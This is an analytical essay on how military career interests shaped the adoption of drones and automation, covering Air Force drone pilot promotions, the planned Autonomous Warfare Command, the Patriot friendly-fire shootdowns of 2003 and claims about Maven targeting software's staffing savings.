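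A tanker makes good military sense because refuelling in the air lets crewed jets fly further from the ship. It also threatens few of the missions that fighter pilots care about. Military need and career interest both favour a tanker, so their effects can't be distinguished in this example. Byrnes (2020), who served in an Air Force drone training wing, describes a similar preference in *Synchronizing Change and Air Force Culture*. He writes that Air Force fighter pilots accept a robotic "loyal wingman" more readily than a drone flown by a crew in a cockpit on the ground.

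The Navy is training warrant officers as aerial vehicle operators to run the Stingray. The Naval Institute essay predicts trouble over where they fit in naval aviation's hierarchy. In a precedent from the 1960s, the Navy barred naval flight officers, who serve in the crew but don't pilot the aircraft, from commanding squadrons.

Surface warfare officers hadn't wanted the DASH drone, but they quickly adopted later ones. American forces first flew the Israeli-designed Pioneer from the battleship USS Iowa in 1986, and according to *Culture and Drones*, surface officers have led naval drone aviation ever since. A scouting drone let a ship's captain see farther without taking work from surface officers. That fits the career explanation, but DASH didn't take their work either, and they still neglected it.

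### Who flew the Predator

The Predator changed many more careers. Its pilot sits in a ground station, often in Nevada, next to an enlisted sensor operator who runs the cameras, while the aircraft flies over another continent. The US Air Force had about 50 drone pilots in the late 1990s. By 2013 it had more than 1,300 and was training more of them than fighter and bomber pilots combined, according to *Manning the Next Unmanned Air Force* (2013), a Brookings Institution paper by Hoagland, then an Air Force colonel.

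Until 2010 all Air Force drone pilots came from crewed aircraft, and few volunteered. Hoagland, a squadron commander during the expansion of 2008 and 2009, recalls that commanders had about two weeks to supply names, with very little guidance, and that most sent captains from the bottom half of the eligible group. Some had failed flying checks and others had disciplinary problems. *The Glass Ceiling for Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Spinetta, 2013) reports that General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force's chief of staff, admitted in 2008 that the service's personnel policies had turned the drone community into a "leper colony".

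Schwartz created a separate career field for drone pilots, 18X, in October 2010. The Air Force still had trouble filling it. In fiscal year 2012 it found 1,128 people for 1,129 training places in crewed aircraft but only 123 for 150 drone places. At the Air Force Academy, which filled its places for crewed aircraft first, 63 per cent of the 2012 drone candidates came from the bottom quarter of their class.

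Hoagland reported that in 2011 and 2012, 33 per cent of drone candidates washed out of flight screening, the short course before pilot training proper, compared with 10 per cent of candidates for crewed aircraft. About 85 per cent of those who washed out did so because of problems such as airsickness or poor academic results, not by choice. People often cite Hoagland for the claim that drone pilots left the service at three times the rate of other pilots, and Atherton wrote in *No One Wants To Be A Drone Pilot, U.S. Air Force Discovers* that they "quit" at that rate, but the figures are for students who had not yet become pilots.

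Even among students, the threefold difference isn't a fair comparison, because the two groups took different courses. Drone candidates trained for seven weeks with 39 hours of flying, while the others trained for a month with 18 hours. Both groups flew a small propeller aeroplane, the only crewed aircraft the drone candidates would ever fly. Researchers at an Air Force laboratory had already concluded that automation was reducing drone pilots' need for traditional flying skills and that monitoring and shared decision-making mattered more.

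Pilots appear to have designed an entry test for the new job of flying drones that resembled their own. The Air Force's stated reason, which is plausible, was that drone pilots share controlled airspace with other aircraft and need a feel for it. Everyone who passed the screening completed the rest of the training. The screening may have selected well, or the later courses may not have required much of what it tested.

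### Promotion and command

Promotion figures are a better measure of how the Air Force valued its drone pilots. Spinetta quotes a 2012 letter in which two senior senators complained that the share of drone officers promoted to major had fallen from 96 to 78 per cent in five years, while the share in other fields stayed between 91 and 96 per cent. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives yearly promotion rates for four types of pilot. The table shows the average of these rates, with each promotion board weighted equally.

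| Type of pilot | To major, 2006–2012 | To major, 2014–2017 | To lieutenant colonel, 2006–2012 | To lieutenant colonel, 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 86% | 93% | 54% | 75% |
| Fighter | 97% | 98% | 82% | 83% |
| Bomber | 93% | 96% | 79% | 76% |
| Mobility (such as transport) | 92% | 93% | 73% | 71% |

GAO concluded that drone pilots' promotion rates had been generally similar to other pilots' since 2013. That is fair for bomber and mobility pilots, but fighter pilots, the Air Force's dominant group, still did better than drone pilots on all five later boards for lieutenant colonel, by seven to ten percentage points. So few drone pilots are considered that a few officers can noticeably change the promotion rate. In 2017, the board considered only 20 and promoted 15. Even fewer are considered for colonel. In 2016, the Air Force promoted one of five eligible drone pilots to that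 rank, compared with 32 of 51 fighter pilots.

For drone pilots, command posts were scarcer than promotions. Spinetta found that almost every serving general who was a pilot had commanded a wing, the formation above a group of squadrons. In 2013 drone pilots had one wing to command, while fighter pilots, the dominant specialty, had 26. The drone wing, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, had eight squadrons, whereas fighter wings normally had two or three. Between 1964 and 2013 the Air Force cut its fighter squadrons from 79 to 54 but increased its fighter wings from 21 to 26.

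The rules reinforced this. The board that selected commanders in October 2012 had no category for drones, and it required candidates to have 50 recent flying hours in the category they were applying for, so officers who had spent their whole careers on drones weren't eligible. The rules made an exception for pilots who had been flying training aircraft, but not for those who had been flying armed drones over Afghanistan.

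Some of the shortage of commands resulted from decisions made for practical reasons. The Air Force had put its drones into one big wing to expand quickly during two wars. It then placed new squadrons at existing bases, under wings that mostly flew other aircraft, and planned to put most later squadrons in the National Guard to keep experienced people whose fighter squadrons were closing. Spinetta compares the effect to gerrymandering, though he leaves open whether anyone intended it.

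Drone pilots later gained more opportunities. In 2016 the Air Force began setting up additional drone bases, and by 2018 it had given the career field its own manager. But headquarters jobs for drone pilots, which prepare officers for senior rank, remained rare. In fiscal year 2018, 83 staff posts called for a drone pilot and 330 for a fighter pilot. That is about one post for every 29 drone pilots the Air Force required, compared with one for every 12 fighter pilots. Officials told GAO that drone pilots had fewer posts because their career field was new.

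### Why the drone crews fell behind

Drone pilots' low promotion rates may reflect weaker records rather than prejudice on promotion boards. According to Hoagland, the boards had instructions to promote them at least at the average rate, but the candidates' records weren't good enough. Commanders had sent weaker officers to fly drones. Those officers then flew six days a week, so some missed the courses and master's degrees that boards look for. If there was bias, most of it came earlier, when commanders decided which pilots they could spare. Even then, commanders who kept their best captains may have cared more about their squadrons' next missions than about the future of their specialty.

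The new career field only partly explains the later improvement, though Air Force officials give it most of the credit and say it attracted more competitive people. Officers usually need about fifteen years' service before they are considered for lieutenant colonel, so lieutenants who entered the field in 2010 couldn't have been on the lists for 2013. The candidates in those years must have been older officers, many of them pilots who had converted from crewed aircraft. Political pressure, however, had grown by 2013. The defence secretary had ordered the Air Force in 2011 to give drone officers a better route to senior posts, and Congress then demanded a written plan by June 2013 for raising their promotion rates. This fits Posen's account of civilian intervention better than it fits slow change from within.

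Drone pilots left in large numbers, though nobody has shown that they left at three times the rate of others. In 2015 the Air Force needed 300 new drone pilots a year but was training 180 and losing 240, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Help for the Crispy RPA Force*. Drone pilots each flew 900 to 1,100 hours a year, compared with 200 to 300 for pilots of crewed aircraft. General Hawk Carlisle, the head of Air Combat Command, told a Senate subcommittee that the shortage came from rising demand without enough people and training to meet it. He denied that tension between pilots of crewed and uncrewed aircraft had caused it, the magazine reported.

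Carlisle was defending his own organisation, but the hours drone pilots worked support his account, and fighter pilots were leaving too. Washuk (2016), in *Grounding the RPA Force*, a research paper for the Air Force's staff college, put the shortage of fighter pilots at 520 in 2015 and expected it to grow. He says drone pilots left because of overwork, low status and poor promotion prospects. These causes are difficult to separate, since overworked pilots also miss the courses that lead to promotion.

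The Air Force announced plans to double its training of drone pilots and to raise their retention bonus from $650 to $1,500 a month. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Air Force faces substantial shortfall* (2020) reported that in 2019 it still had only 1,320 of its 1,652 authorised drone pilots. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) adds that the career field was too new for the Air Force to predict how many of its pilots would stay. Such a shortage gives an air force a reason to automate that is unrelated to anyone's status, because software that lets one pilot handle several aircraft becomes attractive when pilots are expensive to keep and always in short supply.

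### How Air Force culture also helped

Resistance from fighter pilots and pressure from outsiders only partly explain how the Air Force came to adopt the Predator. Caitlin Lee, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation who wrote her doctoral thesis on the programme, concludes that competing cultural norms explain the service's "uneven and halting" approach to the aircraft. In her account, culture explains successes in military innovation as well as failures. The Air Force's attachment to flying worked against a drone, but its officers held other beliefs that could favour one, and the result at any time depended on which belief prevailed.

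Lee finds a similar pattern in earlier drones. Tactical Air Command, the home of the fighter force, at first resisted using reconnaissance drones in Vietnam but later embraced them. By 1970 its leaders had become very sensitive to casualties, an obvious reason to use aircraft without crews. But drone use declined after the Air Force moved the drones from its bomber command to Tactical Air Command. Outside pressure mattered for the Predator too. Lee notes that Congress routinely funded more Predators than the Air Force had requested.

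Some of the Predator's supporters were fighter pilots, the group it threatened. According to *Culture and Drones*, General John Jumper had the aircraft armed, and in 2006 General David Deptula, a former F-15 pilot, took control of the drone programmes away from the aviators in the headquarters operations directorate. Other fighter pilots opposed Deptula, but he secured a permanent office and a full training course for the programmes. *Culture and Drones* suggests that only a fighter pilot could have done this. Rosen gives a similar example in Moffett, the battleship officer who built up naval aviation.

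Spinetta adds a case from the 1950s, when bomber pilots ran the Air Force and the intercontinental missile was new. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, wanted money moved from missiles to bombers. General Thomas White, the vice-chief of staff, made the missile the top research priority in 1954 over LeMay's objection. White had spent much of his career as an embassy attaché, so he had less to lose from a shift to missiles. He later recalled telling colleagues that the missile build-up was "not good for the traditional Air Force" but vital for the country.

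Pilots' standards may also have made the Predator safer. According to *Culture and Drones*, its accident rate was nine times that of the F-16 while the Air Force regarded it as expendable. General Ron Keys, another fighter pilot, then had the service investigate Predator accidents as seriously as those of crewed aircraft, and about a year later the two rates were roughly equal. The commentary doesn't give the number of crashes or flying hours, and crews were also gaining experience, which could explain some of the improvement. Still, if even part of it came from the aviators' habits, their insistence on treating a drone as a proper aircraft reduced accidents as well as protecting their careers.

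Air Force pilots landed the Predator by hand, while the US Army used automatic landing and had enlisted soldiers operate its drones. Comparing the two services' landing losses per hour flown would help show whether the Air Force lost more Predators by keeping pilots at the controls, or whether the pilots prevented enough losses to justify their wages. The comparison would have to allow for differences in the age of the aircraft and in their missions, because a newer design with better sensors would crash less often whoever was supervising it.

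### Who flies and who chooses the target

All of these cases are about which people operate a machine. After pilots moved from the cockpit to the ground, people still watched the video, decided whom to attack and released the weapon, and the growth of the drone force created thousands of jobs. An air force that lets software nominate targets may need fewer people to find them, so the old disputes are an imperfect guide to how it will behave.

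Medals show which work a service rewards. Hoagland quotes the scholar Peter Singer on the 2006 attack that killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Drone crews spent more than 600 hours tracking him and then pointed a laser at his compound. An F-16 pilot flew for six minutes, faced no enemy fire and dropped a bomb on the laser spot. The pilot received the Distinguished Flying Cross, and the drone crews got a thank-you note from a general.

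Finding and confirming the target, which is much of what targeting software now speeds up, won no medal. If services defend the jobs they reward, imagery analysts can expect less protection than fighter pilots had. Halperin's theory predicted this about Predator pilots, and it holds up reasonably well. Career interests affected who got the wings, the staff posts and the senior ranks, but did little to limit the number of drone pilots. By 2020, according to Byrnes, the crews of the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, were the biggest tactical aviation community in the Air Force.

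### A new career interest in 2026

The Pentagon is now building a powerful command and the career fields to staff it, both of which Predator crews lacked for most of their history. Hegseth's September order set up Project Agincourt, a small organisation preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. Owen West, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, leads it with Max Strasiser, a senior chief petty officer in the Navy SEALs. According to the National Law Review, the project already recommends how the services should divide their investments, coordinates with them on personnel, and is developing a new way to buy autonomous systems.

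West and Strasiser set a timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The services were to receive direction on career fields and ratings for robotics by 4 December. Talks with Congress about the command's authorities were to follow by the end of December, and the nomination of a four-star commander by 7 January 2027, well ahead of the command's own October deadline.

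Vincent writes that the command needs a new law, but the National Law Review says the president can create it under existing authority if he notifies Congress within 60 days, and that only the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The memo notes that if Congress refuses, the defence secretary can still delegate the authorities he already has. The Senate committee proposed a similar command in section 917 of its defence bill. It would be called the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command and would have units from each service, dedicated career fields and authority over operational tests. The House had no equivalent provision when the National Law Review described the bill.

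The Army moved first, issuing guidance on 1 October that orders a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and autonomous units in aviation, armour, artillery, supply and engineering, alongside the larger robotics career fields. The Army wants several kinds of system in service by fiscal year 2028, including autonomous fires and systems for reconnaissance and "target acquisition". With the reconnaissance and target acquisition systems, the new career fields extend beyond driving vehicles to finding targets.

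So far events seem to fit Posen's account better than Rosen's, because a civilian secretary has bypassed the services and put outsiders in charge. Rosen would expect the lasting effects to come much later, from the career fields. According to Hoagland, an officer can take up to 20 years to rise from second lieutenant to colonel, so one who enters a robotics field in 2027 may not make colonel until the mid-2040s. The first commanders will have to come from other specialties, as the first commanders of Predator squadrons did.

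A separate command doesn't guarantee promotions either. Officials want the new command to have powers like those of US Special Operations Command, which Congress created in the 1980s. Hoagland reports that before September 2001 the Army's yearly list of new brigadier generals usually included one special operations officer. The December 2012 list included three out of 34, although special operations troops made up only 2 per cent of the Army. Two long wars in which commanders badly needed these troops seem to have helped their officers' careers more than the command did.

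A career field for robotic systems can give its members a stake in autonomy well before any of them becomes a general. It has a school that needs students and instructors, posts that someone must justify each year, and promotion boards that compare its members with one another. The number of posts depends on how many robotic systems the service buys, so a captain who writes a requirement for more of them improves her prospects. People who doubt the systems are less likely to join, and members who become sceptical have a reason to keep quiet.

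Section 917 would strengthen that interest by putting the career fields and the operational tests in the same command. Officers whose promotions depend on autonomous systems would then help judge whether those systems work. The Pentagon might want this anyway because, as at Special Operations Command, people who will use equipment in combat have good reason to test it honestly. But users of targeting software are usually far from the people it may wrongly identify, so they may have less reason to test it honestly.

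A career field can want more robots and still want people operating them. If every drone needs an operator, a larger fleet means more posts, but if one soldier can supervise fifty drones, the field may stay small even as the fleet grows. Washuk, an Air Force major, wrote in support of drone crews in a paper subtitled "Why Machine Needs Man", warning that without operators the aircraft would be an expensive static display. Robotics soldiers may one day make the same case. Engineers and acquisition officers in the new organisations have less reason to, because their work doesn't depend on the number of operators. What these career fields push for will therefore depend partly on whether the services fill them mainly with people who operate the machines or with people who design and buy them.

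## What accident investigations show: the Patriot missile crews

Accident inquiries give better evidence of how well people did the work than the promotion records of drone pilots, which show only who got the posts. One of the best-documented cases is the Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Since 1984 it has had a mode that fires without human approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets in eleven days, killing three airmen.

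### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van called the engagement control station. According to course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a tactical control officer in the van identifies objects and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant fires the missile. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and the Air Force controls the airspace above them.

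The computer keeps a running record, called a track, of each object on the radar. It classifies the object by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft with working equipment replies automatically. The crew can add information the radar lacks, such as where friendly aircraft are supposed to be.

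In semi-automatic mode, Patriot doesn't fire until an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop. The operator can abort the missile in flight in both modes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, complains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points where a crew can influence an engagement.

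An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among ordinary air traffic, where misidentification is more likely. The Army therefore initially told crews not to use the automatic mode. They used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to direct each step of the engagement. Hawley writes that the apparent success made the Army complacent, and that it came to rely on the automatic mode without good reason.

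### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query and got no answer, so they fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

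The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used unencrypted IFF codes, but the battery had not loaded them.

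The crew knew very little about the airspace around them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they had had more information about the surrounding airspace.

Accounts of how long the crew had to decide differ widely. The British Ministry of Defence says about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, which would include the missile's flight. The British figure deserves the most weight, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses. The inquiry also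 concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If the British figure is right, the crew had some time to review the classification but almost no information with which to check it.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any missile was fired. According to Hawley, they left the computers in automatic mode but had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone switched a launcher to ready.

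On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director meant only to prepare the launchers. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either didn't know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The missile switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a nearby Navy F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier.

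US Central Command's investigation instead found that two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley's 2007 review also says that the system misclassified the jet. If so, a better view of friendly flights might have helped the crews identify it. But if the track was false, as Hawley wrote later, there was no aircraft to identify, and the crews would have had to question whether the track was real.

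Hawley's later account also shows how an extra human step can fail. The standby rule gave a person the final say on firing, but the order that permitted firing sounded like an order to prepare.

### Two out of eleven

American Patriot units engaged eleven targets in the invasion: nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and the two jets. Friendly aircraft therefore made up 18 per cent of engagements. Hawley reports this figure, which led the Army to ask for his assessment. It is imprecise because there were so few engagements. If they were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The share also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Patriots had shot down ninety Iraqi missiles and the same two jets, it would have been about 2 per cent.

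The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, compared the shootdowns with larger totals. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or 20,500 for each friendly jet shot down. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft.

These figures are compatible with the 18 per cent. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even very rare misclassifications could make friendly aircraft a large share of what the system shot at. In those conditions, a crew is most useful for catching rare false alarms. The Defense Science Board concluded that the Army had instead given crews a largely automatic protocol, suited to heavy missile attacks, and trained them to trust the software.

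### Hawley on training and experience

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people at the base and watching crews train.

They found that the Army tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions in the battery's van and at battalion headquarters. Training consisted largely of set drills, and crews who were good at the drills believed they were ready for combat. Earlier tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but little of this had reached the training courses. Hawley quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

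Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The crew's skill therefore matters as much as filled posts, enough time and the power to refuse. In the Tornado case, both posts in the van were filled and the crew had the authority to hold fire.

Hawley only partly supports the claim that the Army thought automation let it use less skilled people. He says that Patriot's developers assumed automation would reduce training requirements, and that after the 1991 war the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. But he cites no order or budget document that gives automation as the reason for those cuts, so the link between the assumption and the cuts is a plausible inference. He also doesn't say how much money the cuts saved or that the Army reduced the number of people in the van.

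The Army was also shrinking after the Cold War, which could have left crews less experienced regardless of what anyone believed about the software. Hawley himself blames routine personnel practices that move soldiers on before they become proficient. Another cause, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), was training. For twelve years the Army had trained control officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

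Another of Hawley's arguments weakens the cost explanation. He thinks people are so bad at watching an automatic system for long periods that he no longer knows what training would be adequate. If he is right, a generous training budget would have reduced the danger but not removed it.

### Hawley and the official inquiries

The official inquiries agree with Hawley about much of what went wrong, but not always about the crews. Central Command found that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had followed their rules of engagement, and it blamed the aircraft's IFF failure, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command found no negligence. The Ministry of Defence also accepted that the crew had obeyed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes, along with the classification criteria, the training, the routes given to aircraft and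 the faulty IFF.

Central Command was harder on the soldiers in the F/A-18 case. NBC News reported that it found they had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain the finding. The Army's board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and says the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that White's father, an Air Force veteran, didn't hold the soldiers responsible either.

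The recommended reprimand resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, since the tactical director was close to the accident and appeared to have had a chance to stop it. The wider pattern fits her idea less well, because the same Army board also criticised the Army's training, and the British inquiry listed the software's criteria first among the contributory factors.

Hawley has a stake in this conclusion. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and his profession gains influence if the Army accepts that it neglected human factors. But the Defense Science Board, whose members included retired generals and engineers from defence companies, also called for more operator involvement and control. Better crew training would not have fixed the Tornado's faulty transponder, however. The board put even more emphasis on IFF, which had performed badly in many exercises,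 and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

### What changed after 2003

The Air Force was the first to act. After the second incident it barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved each engagement. This restored human approval but moved it to people outside the battery. Hawley says it effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The Air Force had an obvious safety reason for the restriction, but it also gained control over another service's weapon. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

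In 2004, the U.S. Army announced satellite radio links for battalion headquarters and better software for identifying aircraft (*Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*). It also added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted the system can be wrong. But the Army didn't lengthen training by much, and crews still moved to other assignments too soon.

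A 2006 test of new Patriot software let the Army check whether the changes had worked. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that simulated shoot-downs of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. Officials mostly ignored these problems in the request to release the software. The test rules treated soldiers' performance as a support matter rather than part of the system's performance, so a programme could look successful even if its crew couldn't use the system. This is better evidence of institutional bias than the accidents are, because the officials involved already had the test results.

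### The USS Vincennes

The Patriot crews trusted a system that was wrong, but the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser, misread better information from their Aegis combat system. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported a fighter descending towards them, but the Navy's investigation found from the ship's recordings that Aegis had tracked the airliner climbing and had picked up its civilian code.

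Aegis supplied the airliner's correct height and code but left the crew to work out what the aircraft was, so some accounts go a little too far in saying that the crew rejected the machine's correct identification. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew understood the data. That is different from distrusting the computer, so this isn't a clear case of algorithm aversion. Still, software that simply compared the height and code with those of a normal airliner might have done better than the crew.

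Hawley lists the Vincennes among the cases that Patriot's developers should have learned from. Yet in 2006 the Army tested, as one of its remedies, a new coordination centre at battalion headquarters. He compares it to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser, the kind of room where the Vincennes crew made their mistake. More people and data may help a crew when little is happening, but they can also spread a false report faster.

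### The engagements nobody investigated

Both kinds of accident come from a biased sample, because inquiries follow disasters. If a Patriot operator in 2003 recognized a jet as friendly and stopped the launch, no board investigated. Hawley mentions reports of near misses in the 1991 war, but only as anecdotes. The inquiries therefore can't show whether human approval prevented more errors than it caused.

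Motives are even harder to establish, because the boards were looking for causes and culpable acts, not the reasons behind a personnel policy ten years earlier. General Vane did ask how the branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, and Hawley answered with a diagram of causes that he describes as broad and conceptual. Much of the underlying record is classified, including the Army board's reports and the full Defense Science Board study, so the public explanation of the F/A-18 incident depends heavily on Hawley.

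### Smaller crews and a merged specialty

The Army has since said that it wants fewer people in air defence units' control rooms and at their launchers. Major General Frank Lozano, who ran its missile and space programmes, told Defense News that AI-enabled fire control would help "reduce the manpower footprint" (*Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome*, 2025). A launcher now has a crew of at least two or three. For Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence of the United States, the Army might put missiles in containers or in the ground, test them remotely and send somebody to check them every couple of weeks.

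Lozano's plan for the control room starts with a list of what operators do at each terminal. The Army would then identify the data used in each decision, write down how to judge that data, and write software to judge it the same way. At certain points the software would have to return the decision to a person. The plan divides work between people and software much more explicitly than the Patriot's original design, which Hawley criticised for leaving operators with whatever the computer couldn't handle.

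By October 2025, Lozano was talking about "minimal manning" in some engagement centres, though he conceded that the technology wasn't ready (Defense One, *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units*, 2025). Defense One also noted that it is difficult to bring human decision-makers up to date after they have relied on AI to watch the battlefield, a difficulty Vane's crews also had in their one minute of panic.

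Lozano gave the clearest statement in this case of a wish to use fewer people, but he didn't say that the aim was to save money. He also mentioned mass attacks, too much data and the mental load on soldiers. The danger to crews is another reason to keep them small. Iran has repeatedly tried to hit American air defenders, and in Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts*, a senior warrant officer said his soldiers accept that they are the enemy's "No. 1 target".

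The Army is also reorganising the specialties that run Patriot. Soldiers in 14E operate and fire the system, while those in 14T maintain and prepare the launchers. In April 2026 the Army announced a new specialty, 14W, due to start on 1 October with about 300 soldiers. Army Times' *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (2026) described it as a merger of 14E and 14T. But Colonel Angela Chipman, an Army personnel officer, told Task & Purpose that both would remain and become "slightly smaller", so the merger is only partial for now.

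None of the officials quoted gave AI as a reason for creating 14W. Chipman spoke of versatile soldiers and of units under constant demand. The formal title is "Systems Repairer", and the U.S. Army's *Establishment of Military Occupational Specialty (MOS) 14W* (2026) lists duties that are mostly finding and fixing faults on Patriot and several other air-defence systems. But the announcement also presents the new specialty as an improvement on "disparate operator and maintainer skillsets", which suggests that some of these soldiers will work at the console too.

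That would matter for Hawley's argument, because he thought operators already spent too little time managing air battles. Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026) warns of burnout and a doubled mental workload, since fire control is mainly computer work and launcher work is mainly mechanical. It notes that the Army is similarly merging its drone operator and repairer jobs, but small drones are simpler than the aircraft they replace, while Patriot has become more complicated. If 14W soldiers mostly do repairs and leave the console to 14E specialists, the merger might give those specialists more practice.

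The Army could assign fewer people to watch each weapon and still employ more air defenders. It plans to enlarge its air and missile defence force by 30 per cent over eight years and add three Patriot battalions, according to Defense Daily's *Army Looks To Grow Air and Missile Defense Forces By 30 Percent*. Soldiers no longer needed on each launcher could staff the new units.

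## What staffing and cost figures show

Officials and journalists often cite the Maven Smart System as proof that targeting software already reduces the need for staff. Using it, about 20 soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the work of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If that held outside exercises, a commander could do the same work with 99 per cent fewer people, and there would be strong pressure to cut reviewers' posts.

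### Twenty people against two thousand

The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It takes up one paragraph of a paper mostly about contracts and leadership. Probasco cites no source for either number, doesn't name the exercise, and doesn't define the "performance" that the corps matched. Performance could mean targets handled per day, minutes from detection to attack, or the share of attacks that hit the right thing.

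The corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which participants practise the whole targeting process, up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the first exercise, in late 2020, when an algorithm spotted an inflatable tank in the open at Fort Liberty and a Marine missile system hit it. The "digital target pass" took 743 minutes. By August 2024, according to the corps's deputy commander, it took less than one minute. Passing data to a weapon faster is useful, but a reviewer has very little to worry about when the target is an inflatable tank in an open field.

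The date of the result is also uncertain. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) puts it in 2022, while CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Both rely on the 2024 study, so neither independently confirms the result.

The 2003 side of the comparison is easier to check. The cell that handled urgent targets was part of a much larger air operations centre in Saudi Arabia. According to the US Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a compilation of statistics from the war, the whole centre had 672 staff beforehand and 1,966 on 21 March 2003. The 1,966 figure is close enough to "more than two thousand" to suggest that the latter counts the entire centre, though Probasco may have had another number in mind.

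If the inference is right, the comparison is badly lopsided, because the centre's staff did much more than handle urgent targets. They ran an air war of 41,404 sorties in 30 days, including refuelling and airlift, and managed about 1,200 airspace restrictions a day. Only 156 missions went after "time-sensitive" targets, meaning leaders, terrorists and suspected weapons of mass destruction. Another 686 went after other mobile or important targets, for a combined 28 missions a day. Twenty people who could handle 28 such targets a day would be doing well, but they would be doing only a small part of the work that the 1,966 staff did.

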